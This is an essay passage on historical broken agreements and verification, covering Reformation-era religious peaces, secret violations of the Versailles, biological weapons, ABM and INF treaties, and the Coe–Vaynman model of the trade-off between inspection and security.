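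To seal the peace, Catherine arranged for her daughter Marguerite to marry Henri of Navarre, a Huguenot prince. Much of the Huguenot nobility came to Paris for the wedding on 18 August 1572. Four days later a gunman wounded Coligny from a house connected with the Guises. The Huguenots demanded justice, some of them with threats. The king and his council decided to kill the Huguenot leaders, and the killing began before dawn on 24 August, St Bartholomew's Day. Catholic crowds and militiamen then murdered ordinary Protestants, probably 2,000 to 3,000 in Paris and several thousand more in the provinces.

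Most historians now reject the idea that the wedding was a trap planned long in advance. A court that wanted to kill all the leaders at once was unlikely to start by shooting one of them, which warned the others. But many people at the time believed it was a trap. Huguenots traced the plot back to Bayonne, and an Italian writer, Camillo Capilupi, praised the king's cunning in a book published within weeks.

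Historians still dispute who hired the gunman and how much the king controlled what followed. Nicola Sutherland rejected the traditional view that Catherine ordered the shooting. Jean-Louis Bourgeon blamed mainly the Guises, Spain and a city in revolt against its king. Arlette Jouanna argues that the king and his council chose to kill the leaders on 23 August because they expected the Huguenots to take revenge. If she is right, the court feared another Meaux and struck first for much the same reason Condé had in 1567. This would explain the order to kill the nobles, but not why Parisians murdered their neighbours, which owed more to religious hatred than to calculation.

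### What people used in place of trust

Oaths were the easiest security to give, but also the weakest. All the estates swore to keep the Peace of Augsburg, but the oath could not settle their disagreements about what its terms meant. French kings tried stronger wording, and their edicts became more ostentatiously reassuring as the crisis deepened, according to Musée protestant. The edict of 1570 was the first they called "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but it did not prevent the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants two years later.

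A hostage gives the person making a promise something to lose. In 1547 Philip of Hesse, a Lutheran prince who had lost a war against Charles V, surrendered after two other princes assured him that he would stay free. They pledged to become prisoners of his sons if the emperor detained him. Charles kept him for five years anyway. The emperor had risked nothing of his own, and the two princes did not give themselves up when Philip's sons called on them to. One of them, Maurice of Saxony, eventually used Philip's imprisonment as a reason to go to war against Charles. The pledge led to punishment for Charles only because Maurice had an army and other reasons to fight.

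The Huguenot nobles showed trust by coming to Paris for the Navarre wedding, but this put their lives in the king's power and gave them no security of equal value in return. Navarre survived by converting to Catholicism, and the court held him until he escaped in 1576.

Surety towns worked better because their walls still protected people after a promise was broken. La Rochelle refused to admit the royal governor after the massacre and withstood a siege in 1573. But the towns could protect only the people inside them, and Coligny was in Paris. The two-year term for holding the towns also ran out in August 1572, the month of the massacre.

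The towns also frightened the other side. A garrison that could resist a treacherous king could also shelter rebels or let in foreign troops. Perhaps for this reason, the terms granted alongside the Edict of Nantes in 1598 limited the arrangement. According to *Édit de Nantes*, Protestants could keep their towns for eight years, but under the king's authority. Later kings extended the term. *La Rochelle im Fokus der absoluten Monarchie* describes how La Rochelle tried for two decades to remain loyal while guarding its independence. In 1628 Louis XIII starved it into surrender, and the next year he took away the Protestants' remaining military rights. They kept their freedom of worship for another 56 years, so it did not depend on the towns alone, but they had no means of resisting when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685.

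From 1576, French edicts set up mixed courts that dealt with smaller breaches. Protestant judges sat beside Catholics, in some courts in equal numbers, so that a Protestant could bring a complaint without facing only religious opponents. This mattered because much of the mistrust came from ordinary non-compliance. The preamble in Musée protestant's *Édit de Nantes (le texte intégral)* (2014) records Catholic complaints that officials had not restored Catholic worship everywhere, and Protestant complaints that the Crown had not carried out earlier edicts. But the judges depended on the king, and Louis XIV abolished the courts before he revoked the Edict of Nantes.

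The Empire's Chamber Court admitted Lutheran judges after 1555, and for a time it handled religious disputes fairly well. Its weak point was the appeal system. In 1588 the Lutheran who governed the archbishopric of Magdeburg was due to sit on the commission that reviewed the court's judgments. Seating him would have meant recognising his right to the archbishopric, which the two sides disputed, so the emperor suspended the commission. Later attempts to hear appeals broke down over monastery cases.

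The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, added outside guarantors. France and Sweden, both parties to the treaties, could act against anyone who broke them. Every signatory also promised to defend the terms against any other, whatever its religion. An injured party first had to seek a friendly settlement or a legal judgment, and the others had to take up arms only if three years passed without a resolution. This delay gave quarrelling princes time to negotiate, but it would not have helped against an ambush like the one at Meaux. The guarantors also had interests of their own. Louis XIV seized territory in the Empire while France was guarantor, and in 1757 France and Sweden cited the guarantee when they joined a war against Prussia.

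The negotiators expected the Pope to object, so they declared in advance that no protest from any churchman or layman, inside or outside the Empire, would have any force against the religious settlement. Pope Innocent X pronounced the offending articles void in a brief dated 26 November 1648. *History of the Christian Church* notes that the treaty remained valid despite the brief.

Logically, the clause had the same defect as Ferdinand's waiver, because anyone who thought the treaty void would think the clause void too. But the Catholic princes had accepted it in public. None of them could later claim to have been waiting for Rome's approval, and after thirty years of war few wanted to. Their public acceptance closed the gap Becanus had left by defending only valid promises to heretics.

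### Was mistrust really to blame?

Fear explains Meaux better than ambition alone does. Condé and Coligny struck when the Crown had just gained 6,000 soldiers. That timing would be odd for opportunists, but it makes sense if they feared that those soldiers were coming for them. Ambition certainly played a part too. The Guises wanted control of the king, and they held Coligny responsible for the murder of their duke in 1563. Lutheran princes grew richer by closing monasteries.

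Changes in strength explain the timing of many of these agreements. History of War's *Peace of St.-Germain, 8 August 1570* says Charles IX decided to make peace because of a Huguenot victory at Arnay-le-Duc that June, while Musée protestant's *Les Guerres de religion* (2015) stresses the moderates' return to influence at court. *History of the Christian Church* argues more broadly that each side tolerated the other only when the minority was strong enough to insist on it.

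The Empire fits this pattern well. Protestants went on taking Church lands for about two decades after 1555, and Catholics did little to stop them. The Catholic revival of the 1570s reopened the quarrel, and the Edict of Restitution followed ten years of Catholic victories. Sweden invaded in 1630, and by 1635 the emperor had to suspend the edict. This is still Fearon's commitment problem, since neither side could credibly promise not to use its future strength. But it had little to do with secrecy, because Ferdinand II published his edict, and inspections in 1555 could not have revealed his intentions, since he was not born until 1578.

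Clearer wording in 1555 might have helped, but it might also have prevented any peace, because each side signed partly in the belief that its own reading would win. Meiern's *Acta Pacis Westphalicæ Publica* records that the Westphalian negotiators were still dealing with Ferdinand's declaration in 1648. For most of the Empire, they stopped arguing about what the estates had meant in 1555 and agreed on a date instead. Whichever confession had held a church or a right of worship in 1624 would generally keep it. Nobody could establish what Ferdinand and the estates had privately understood, but witnesses and account books could show who had held a church. The Empire had no general religious war after that, though exhaustion and a more even balance of power were also partly responsible.

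The strongest evidence against blaming mistrust alone is how long the Peace of Augsburg lasted. Ziegler (2017), in *Trauen und Glauben*, quotes a Saxon councillor who wrote in 1556 that the peace had made "a beginning of trust" between the estates. In 1617 a Saxon envoy at the emperor's court called his time an age of suspicions. Ziegler argues that talk about trust could itself create or destroy it, and dates the gradual breakdown of the Empire's politics from 1586, but war did not break out until more than thirty years later.

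One reason may be that betrayal usually did less harm in Germany. A prince who misjudged his neighbour might lose a monastery or a lawsuit, but he still had his own territory, troops and allies. The Huguenot leaders in Paris could all be killed in one night. German princes could therefore tolerate suspicions that led to killing at the French court.

The war of 1618 began with a dispute in Bohemia, not a breach of the Peace of Augsburg. Protestants there held a separate royal charter that let them build churches on the king's land. They had built two on land that belonged to Catholic clergy. The Protestants counted such land as the king's, but the Catholic authorities did not.

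## How were arms treaties broken in secret?

Unlike Ferdinand II, who published his Edict of Restitution, governments that break arms treaties usually hide what they are doing. They want the forbidden weapons, but they also want their rivals to keep obeying the treaty. In the twentieth century, Germany and the Soviet Union each hid violations for a decade or more.

### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

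The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000. According to Johnson, it also took away Germany's aircraft, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, submarines and chemical weapons. To enforce the terms, the victors created an Inter-Allied Military Control Commission. More than 1,000 of its officers and officials set up headquarters in Berlin, HistoryNet reports, and its teams travelled the country shutting down arms factories.

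The commission had no authority outside Germany. Soviet Russia had not signed the treaty and wanted foreign military expertise, so General Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army, made a secret agreement with the Bolsheviks. Fokker History's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* explains that Germany would help train the Red Army and develop Russia's arms industry. In return, German officers could train and build weapons in Russia. The army ran this cooperation largely outside the civilian government's control.

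War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* counts four secret German bases on Soviet soil. At Lipetsk, south of Moscow, German pilots trained on Dutch-built fighters from 1925. They formally left the army before travelling and went as civilians. At Kama, near Kazan, officers learned to use tanks, including German prototypes that the army called "large tractors". WordDisk's *Kama tank school* lists the later field marshal Walter Model among those who trained there. At Tomka, on the Volga, troops from both countries held exercises with chemical weapons.

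Part of the secret came out in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German firm Junkers had built an aircraft factory near Moscow and that the German army was getting shells from the Soviet Union. Two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, attacked the army's dealings with Moscow in parliament, and the government fell. But the Allies had agreed that month to withdraw the control commission, and the inspectors left at the end of January 1927. Germany kept training pilots at Lipetsk for another six years. After a Berlin magazine hinted in 1929 that some German military aircraft were abroad, a German court sent its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for betraying military secrets.

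The Allies already knew that Germany was cheating at home. In 1925 they cited the commission's findings as a reason to keep troops around Cologne. Then Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties, and the troops left. Britain and France wanted this reconciliation to last, and a quarrel about hidden weapons would have put it at risk.

Political changes eventually made the schools unnecessary. At the Geneva disarmament conference in December 1932, the other powers accepted Germany's claim to equal treatment, and the schools closed the following year. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Britain and France protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger fleet than Versailles allowed.

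Johnson, who worked in 23 archives in five countries, argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without this secret work, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*. That may be too strong, since the bases hosted hundreds of Germans and Hitler's open rearmament was far larger. But the bases did provide experienced instructors and tested designs for that rearmament to start from.

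### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the text the Americans and Soviets agreed on left it out, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

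Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviets were already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when they signed it. They had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, their leaders decided to start a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier and hardier.

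Fear of the United States was part of the reason the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969, and the Americans destroyed their stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 they showed four Soviet officials around former weapons laboratories, but the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

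But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. The scientists had their own motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win support for the programme, reportedly said that party leaders would give no money for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. American openness could do little to reassure officials who gained from the threat and controlled what their colleagues heard about it.

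Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research but answered to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff. Civilian research was good cover because studying a disease to cure it looks much like studying it to spread it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) made the same point while accusing the Soviets of cheating. Soviet scientists made weapons from smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus, among others. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, which broke no treaty.

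### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 km east of Moscow. The Soviet army had a microbiology facility there, Compound 19. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the story reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Early versions wrongly described an explosion and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to their satellite images from that spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They soon concluded that anthrax had escaped from a weapons facility.

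The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was not convinced, because most of it was second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found that charge unsubstantiated. After Soviet doctors presented their case in America in 1988, he called the meat story "completely plausible", and a year later he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

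Meselson had also been asking to visit the city, and in 1992 the new Russian government let him. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) rebuilt the missing records from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that officials had used to pay compensation. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some who had survived, and worked out where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. These locations put 57 of the patients in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge.

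Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. On that day the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of weather reports showed a wind from that direction. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 km away. Bad meat would not have produced a plume-shaped pattern of cases, and Meselson now agreed that the anthrax had come from the facility. Wampler and Blanton report that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

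But this did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention, which allowed research for defence. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the facility released no more than about a gram of anthrax, which could have come from a defensive laboratory. American weapons experts laughed at the figure and thought the facility must have released pounds.

### Defectors and denials

Much better evidence came from inside the programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. He told The Spectator (1993) that he had acted out of "disgust" with the work.

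The British told the Americans, and both governments kept the news to themselves. Five weeks later President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta and did not mention it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that the two leaders had other pressing business, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power. The British and American ambassadors finally delivered a formal protest in May 1990.

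Soviet documents that Hoffman obtained show how earlier lies made it harder for officials to tell the truth. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's past statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." His talking points, preserved in the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, also included an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named. The visits took place in January 1991, and the Western experts went home more suspicious than before.

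Russia admitted to the programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were right, and in May he said so publicly. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected that autumn, and his testimony showed that the accusations had, if anything, understated the programme.

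In September 1992 Russia promised to give British and American experts access to its biological facilities. Zilinskas writes that by 2016 it had still not opened the military ones. He also says that Vladimir Putin reversed Yeltsin's admission after becoming acting president in 1999. Russia has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Some officers had never accepted the admission. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry, told a newspaper that he had used a computer to compare three explanations of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest.

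### What happens after a government catches a cheat?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, thought that arms control experts worried too much about detecting violations and not enough about what would happen next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argues that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains from cheating. Iklé (1961) addressed the same question for a wider audience in *After Detection*.

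Suppose a secret weapon is worth 10 to a government and the other side has a 90% chance of finding it. If the other side's response would cause the government a loss of 20, the expected loss is 18, and the government is better off not cheating. If the response would cause a loss of only 5, the government is better off cheating even when detection is certain, so better inspection would not deter it.

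Iklé considered four kinds of response to a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically. It may take military steps to restore the position it would have been in without the treaty, or go further.

None of these had much effect on Germany in the 1920s. Newspaper readers could learn about the Junkers factory, but the Allies had already decided that good relations with Germany mattered more. The Americans could hardly respond to the Soviet biological programme by making such weapons again to restore the earlier balance, because Nixon had given them up partly on the grounds that they had little military use. World opinion could not turn against the Soviets over Pasechnik's evidence while only a few officials knew of it. Publishing it might also have weakened Gorbachev when Western governments needed his cooperation over Germany. The Sverdlovsk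 evidence was public but disputed, and the American government was poorly placed to win the argument because it had been wrong about yellow rain.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Some violations are too big to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. Because a large radar deep inside a country could help guide such defences, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted an early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border it faced.

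The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Katayev (1986), an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, accepted in an internal note that it contradicted the treaty. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, reports that the CIA had by then privately concluded that it was an early-warning radar meant to fill a gap in coverage, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. This breached the treaty, but was less alarming than a secret plan for a national missile defence would have been.

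In September 1987 the Soviets let members of Congress visit the site and take more than 1,000 photographs, but they still did not admit the violation. Soviet officials said a new American radar in Greenland broke the treaty, and proposed asking for concessions in return for giving up their own radar.

The Americans refused to trade. In August 1988 they declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. They also rejected Gorbachev's offer to turn it into an international space research centre. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" and that the government would dismantle it. He claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a memo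 about bargaining over the radar.

American pressure worked here because Gorbachev wanted the next treaty, which the Americans could withhold, more than he wanted an unfinished radar. He was trying to slow an arms race that his country could not afford.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories until 2001. After that the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence.

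In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how he thought Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty let a country test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy it at sea or in the air. According to Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test might look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

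Russia denied this. It acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's canister near Moscow for foreign military officers and journalists. The Americans stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it. They had briefed their NATO allies, who backed the accusation, but they did not publish their intelligence, so outsiders had to decide which government to believe.

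Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that the target missiles used in American defence tests had a forbidden range, and that armed drones counted as cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three charges and said the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire cruise missiles.

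The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which also freed Russia from its limits. Unlike the Soviet leaders of 1989, Russia's leaders did not want another agreement badly enough to give up the missile. Later that month the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km. It was fired from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, and Putin said the test proved Russia's complaint was right.

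## Why do states refuse agreements that need inspection?

A government that fears secret cheating can ask for inspectors before it signs anything, but its rival often refuses to admit them. Some states refuse because they plan to cheat, but an honest state may also refuse because inspectors who come to count one kind of weapon will see other things too. Several arms agreements failed for this reason or ended up much weaker than the parties had hoped.

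### Earthquakes and the nuclear test ban

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries can use aircraft to collect the radioactive dust that an open-air test scatters. But a test deep underground traps most of its debris, and from far away its main sign is a tremor that can look like a small earthquake.

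Scientists from East and West met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a ban. They concluded that up to 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions as small as 5 kilotons, about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit places where the instruments had recorded an unexplained tremor. Formal talks opened on 31 October, and within days all three powers had stopped testing.

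The scientists had relied on records from a single contained underground explosion. When the Americans set off several more that autumn, the tremors were weaker than expected. This meant that many more earthquakes each year would resemble a 5-kiloton test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a cheat could set off a bomb inside a huge cavity, a trick called decoupling, and muffle the shock by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out of an agreement. An American experiment in 1966 confirmed that decoupling works, though it reduced the shock by a factor of only about 70.

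British prime minister Harold Macmillan suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, so that nobody would have to prove that a particular tremor was suspicious. In early 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty that would have left out the smallest underground tests. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, and in July the Soviets offered three. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and the United States soon followed.

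After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough, but Dean denied it. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. Khrushchev stayed at three, and complained to an American visitor that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number and ended up looking foolish. The two sides also never agreed on how large an area each inspection would cover or who would run it.

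Seven inspections a year instead of three would have made some difference. If instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and five were secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 42% chance of visiting at least one test site with seven visits, and a 20% chance with three. Over three years, the chances would rise to 80% and 49%. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also visit the site of a test and find nothing.

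Repeated cheating would have been risky under either quota, so the gap between seven inspections and three looks too small to explain the failure by itself. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven was too few. Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies, and besides tests he had a shortage of missiles to hide. American satellite photographs had shown by 1961 that he had far fewer long-range missiles than he had boasted of.

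In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could watch the others without entering their territory. It ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

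### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, met in Geneva to try to negotiate an inspection system. In the spring of 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise in which members would declare the laboratories and factories best suited to making weapons. A new organisation would send small teams on announced visits to some of these sites, and a country that suspected a violation could request an investigation.

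On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that his government could not accept the text even with amendments. He argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and biotechnology companies at risk.

Both complaints had some merit. The same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and staff who know that inspectors are coming can clean it. The United States also had secrets to protect. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that Pentagon officials had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, and that the military planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The government called all this defensive, but inspectors might have disagreed.

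The United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry in 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it did not object to inspectors in general. But biological weapons are harder to find by inspection, because a programme can start from one vial of bacteria, whereas an army needs tons of nerve gas. The United States was also not the only obstacle. Some governments cared more about removing export controls on biotechnology than about inspection, and because the United States refused, they never had to say whether they would have signed.

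### How inspection can make an agreement impossible

Both refusals involve what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection that shows compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. The paper uses a model to explain why this can rule out an agreement that both sides would prefer to an arms race or a war.

The model has two states. B can try to build a weapon, and A can watch B, attack it or arm in response. In each period, A either takes one of these costly steps or proposes how to divide what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to accept the offer. B then secretly decides whether to work on the weapon. The work costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and a finished weapon is visible to everyone. If the work fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher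 when B has admitted the monitors.

Without an agreement, B arms, and A may fight to stop it. Both could save these costs if B stayed unarmed and A gave it a better share in return. For this to last, B must expect to lose by cheating. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

As in Fearon's formula, δ is the discount rate. S is the total that the agreement saves the two states, which is the most that A can offer B as a reward for honesty. N is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had the weapon, and P is what B would get if A caught it cheating. The left side is the reward that B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that A detects its cheating. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

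They call the other condition the security requirement. It can be written as

δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

W is A's payoff from a conflict in which it uses everything its inspectors have learned. The other terms on the left give B's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where V is what B can expect if the attempt fails. The right side is the value of everything in dispute from the next period on. If the left side is larger, at least one state will prefer to break the agreement, however that value is divided.

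The valley example illustrates how the conditions interact. With δ still at 0.9, holding the whole valley forever is worth ten harvests. War now is worth 5 harvests to A and 3 to B, but war would be worth 8 to B once it had a new weapon. Each year that B works on the weapon uses up a tenth of a harvest and has a 30% chance of success. If A tolerated this work, it could expect only about 4.2 harvests, less than the 5 from war now, so without an agreement it attacks.

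Suppose first that inspectors learn nothing useful for war. An agreement then works if A would notice B's work at least 56% of the time. A's spies alone would notice it only 30% of the time, but B can let in enough inspectors to make up the difference, and has good reason to.

If each extra ten percentage points of detection also makes war worth 0.1 more to A and 0.1 less to B, deterring B now takes at least 64% detection, because A expects more from war and will leave B a smaller reward. A keeps the agreement as long as detection stays below about 91%, so any level between 64% and about 91% meets both conditions. If each ten points instead changes the value of war by 0.2 for each side, deterring B takes at least 76% detection, but A prefers to attack above about 61%. No level of inspection then meets both conditions, and the communities fight even though both would rather not.

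Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learn nothing except whether B is cheating, the two states can always reach an agreement, however quickly B could arm and however much it would gain by arming. B only has to open up enough that any cheating is certain to be detected. If they are right, fear of secret cheating prevents an agreement only when A also cannot credibly promise not to misuse what its inspectors see.

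This result depends on assumptions that fit some weapons better than others. In the model, A can miss a real weapons programme but never mistakes an innocent activity for one. The test ban negotiators spent years on the problem of such false alarms. The model also assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is more plausible for missile factories than for vials.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

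Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how hard each kind of force was to check. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, so limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors.

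Britain did not want inspections. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French saw how low the stocks were, they might stop believing Britain's promise in the Locarno treaties to help defend them. American officials worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

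Coe and Vaynman add that inspection of land and air forces could have worked, because British and French officials thought it had worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Those officials were too confident, because the inspectors could not reach Germany's secret bases in Russia. A general treaty would have needed inspectors in every country where a member might hide something.

The Cold War evidence is stronger because inspection methods changed while the rivals stayed the same. Talks in 1964 about freezing nuclear forces failed. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space. The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles that moved on trucks, so satellites were not enough. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors near their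 stealth and radar technology.

The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspection, allowing each country to station inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. At Votkinsk, in Russia, the Americans used a scanner to check whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without learning the design of the permitted ones. The scan was a crude physical analogue of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

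New procedures were only part of the change. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders also decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The factories had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but by then Gorbachev ran the country and wanted an agreement. A government's judgment of how risky inspection is may therefore depend on whether it wants a treaty.

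Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or on a wish for military superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks object to treaties mostly because the other side will not accept thorough inspections, and that a state seeking superiority would still rather spend less to get it. The claim about hawks is hard to test, because a senator who dislikes a treaty for any reason can complain about verification. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, even though the treaty provided for on-site inspections. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify it, but they also wanted to keep the option of testing ageing warheads, and better inspection would not have removed that objection.

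The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Still, British officials wrote in private that inspection would expose their weakness, which is hard to explain without the trade-off.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. The second feature matters because inspectors of a technology used everywhere can learn about almost anything.

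| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: possible, with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: possible, with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Some technologies fall in a "dead zone" for agreements, where peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart and inspection would give away other secrets. A satellite with a net for catching debris, for example, could also catch another country's satellite. To be sure what the net was for, a rival might have to study the satellite carrying it so closely that the rival also learned about much else in orbit.

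The pattern is plausible, but deciding whether a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart takes judgement, and scholars who already know which agreements failed may judge differently from negotiators at the time. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone determines whether states accept inspections. Nuclear inspections became acceptable partly because most countries had already decided not to have nuclear weapons.

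### Iraq's missing weapons

A state that has given up its weapons may be unable to prove it, as Iraq was after the Gulf War of 1991. The United Nations required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors see them dismantled. Iraq hid parts of these programmes. It also secretly destroyed many weapons that summer, without inspectors present, and kept few records. When it later said that these weapons were gone, it had little evidence, and inspectors already knew it had lied about others.

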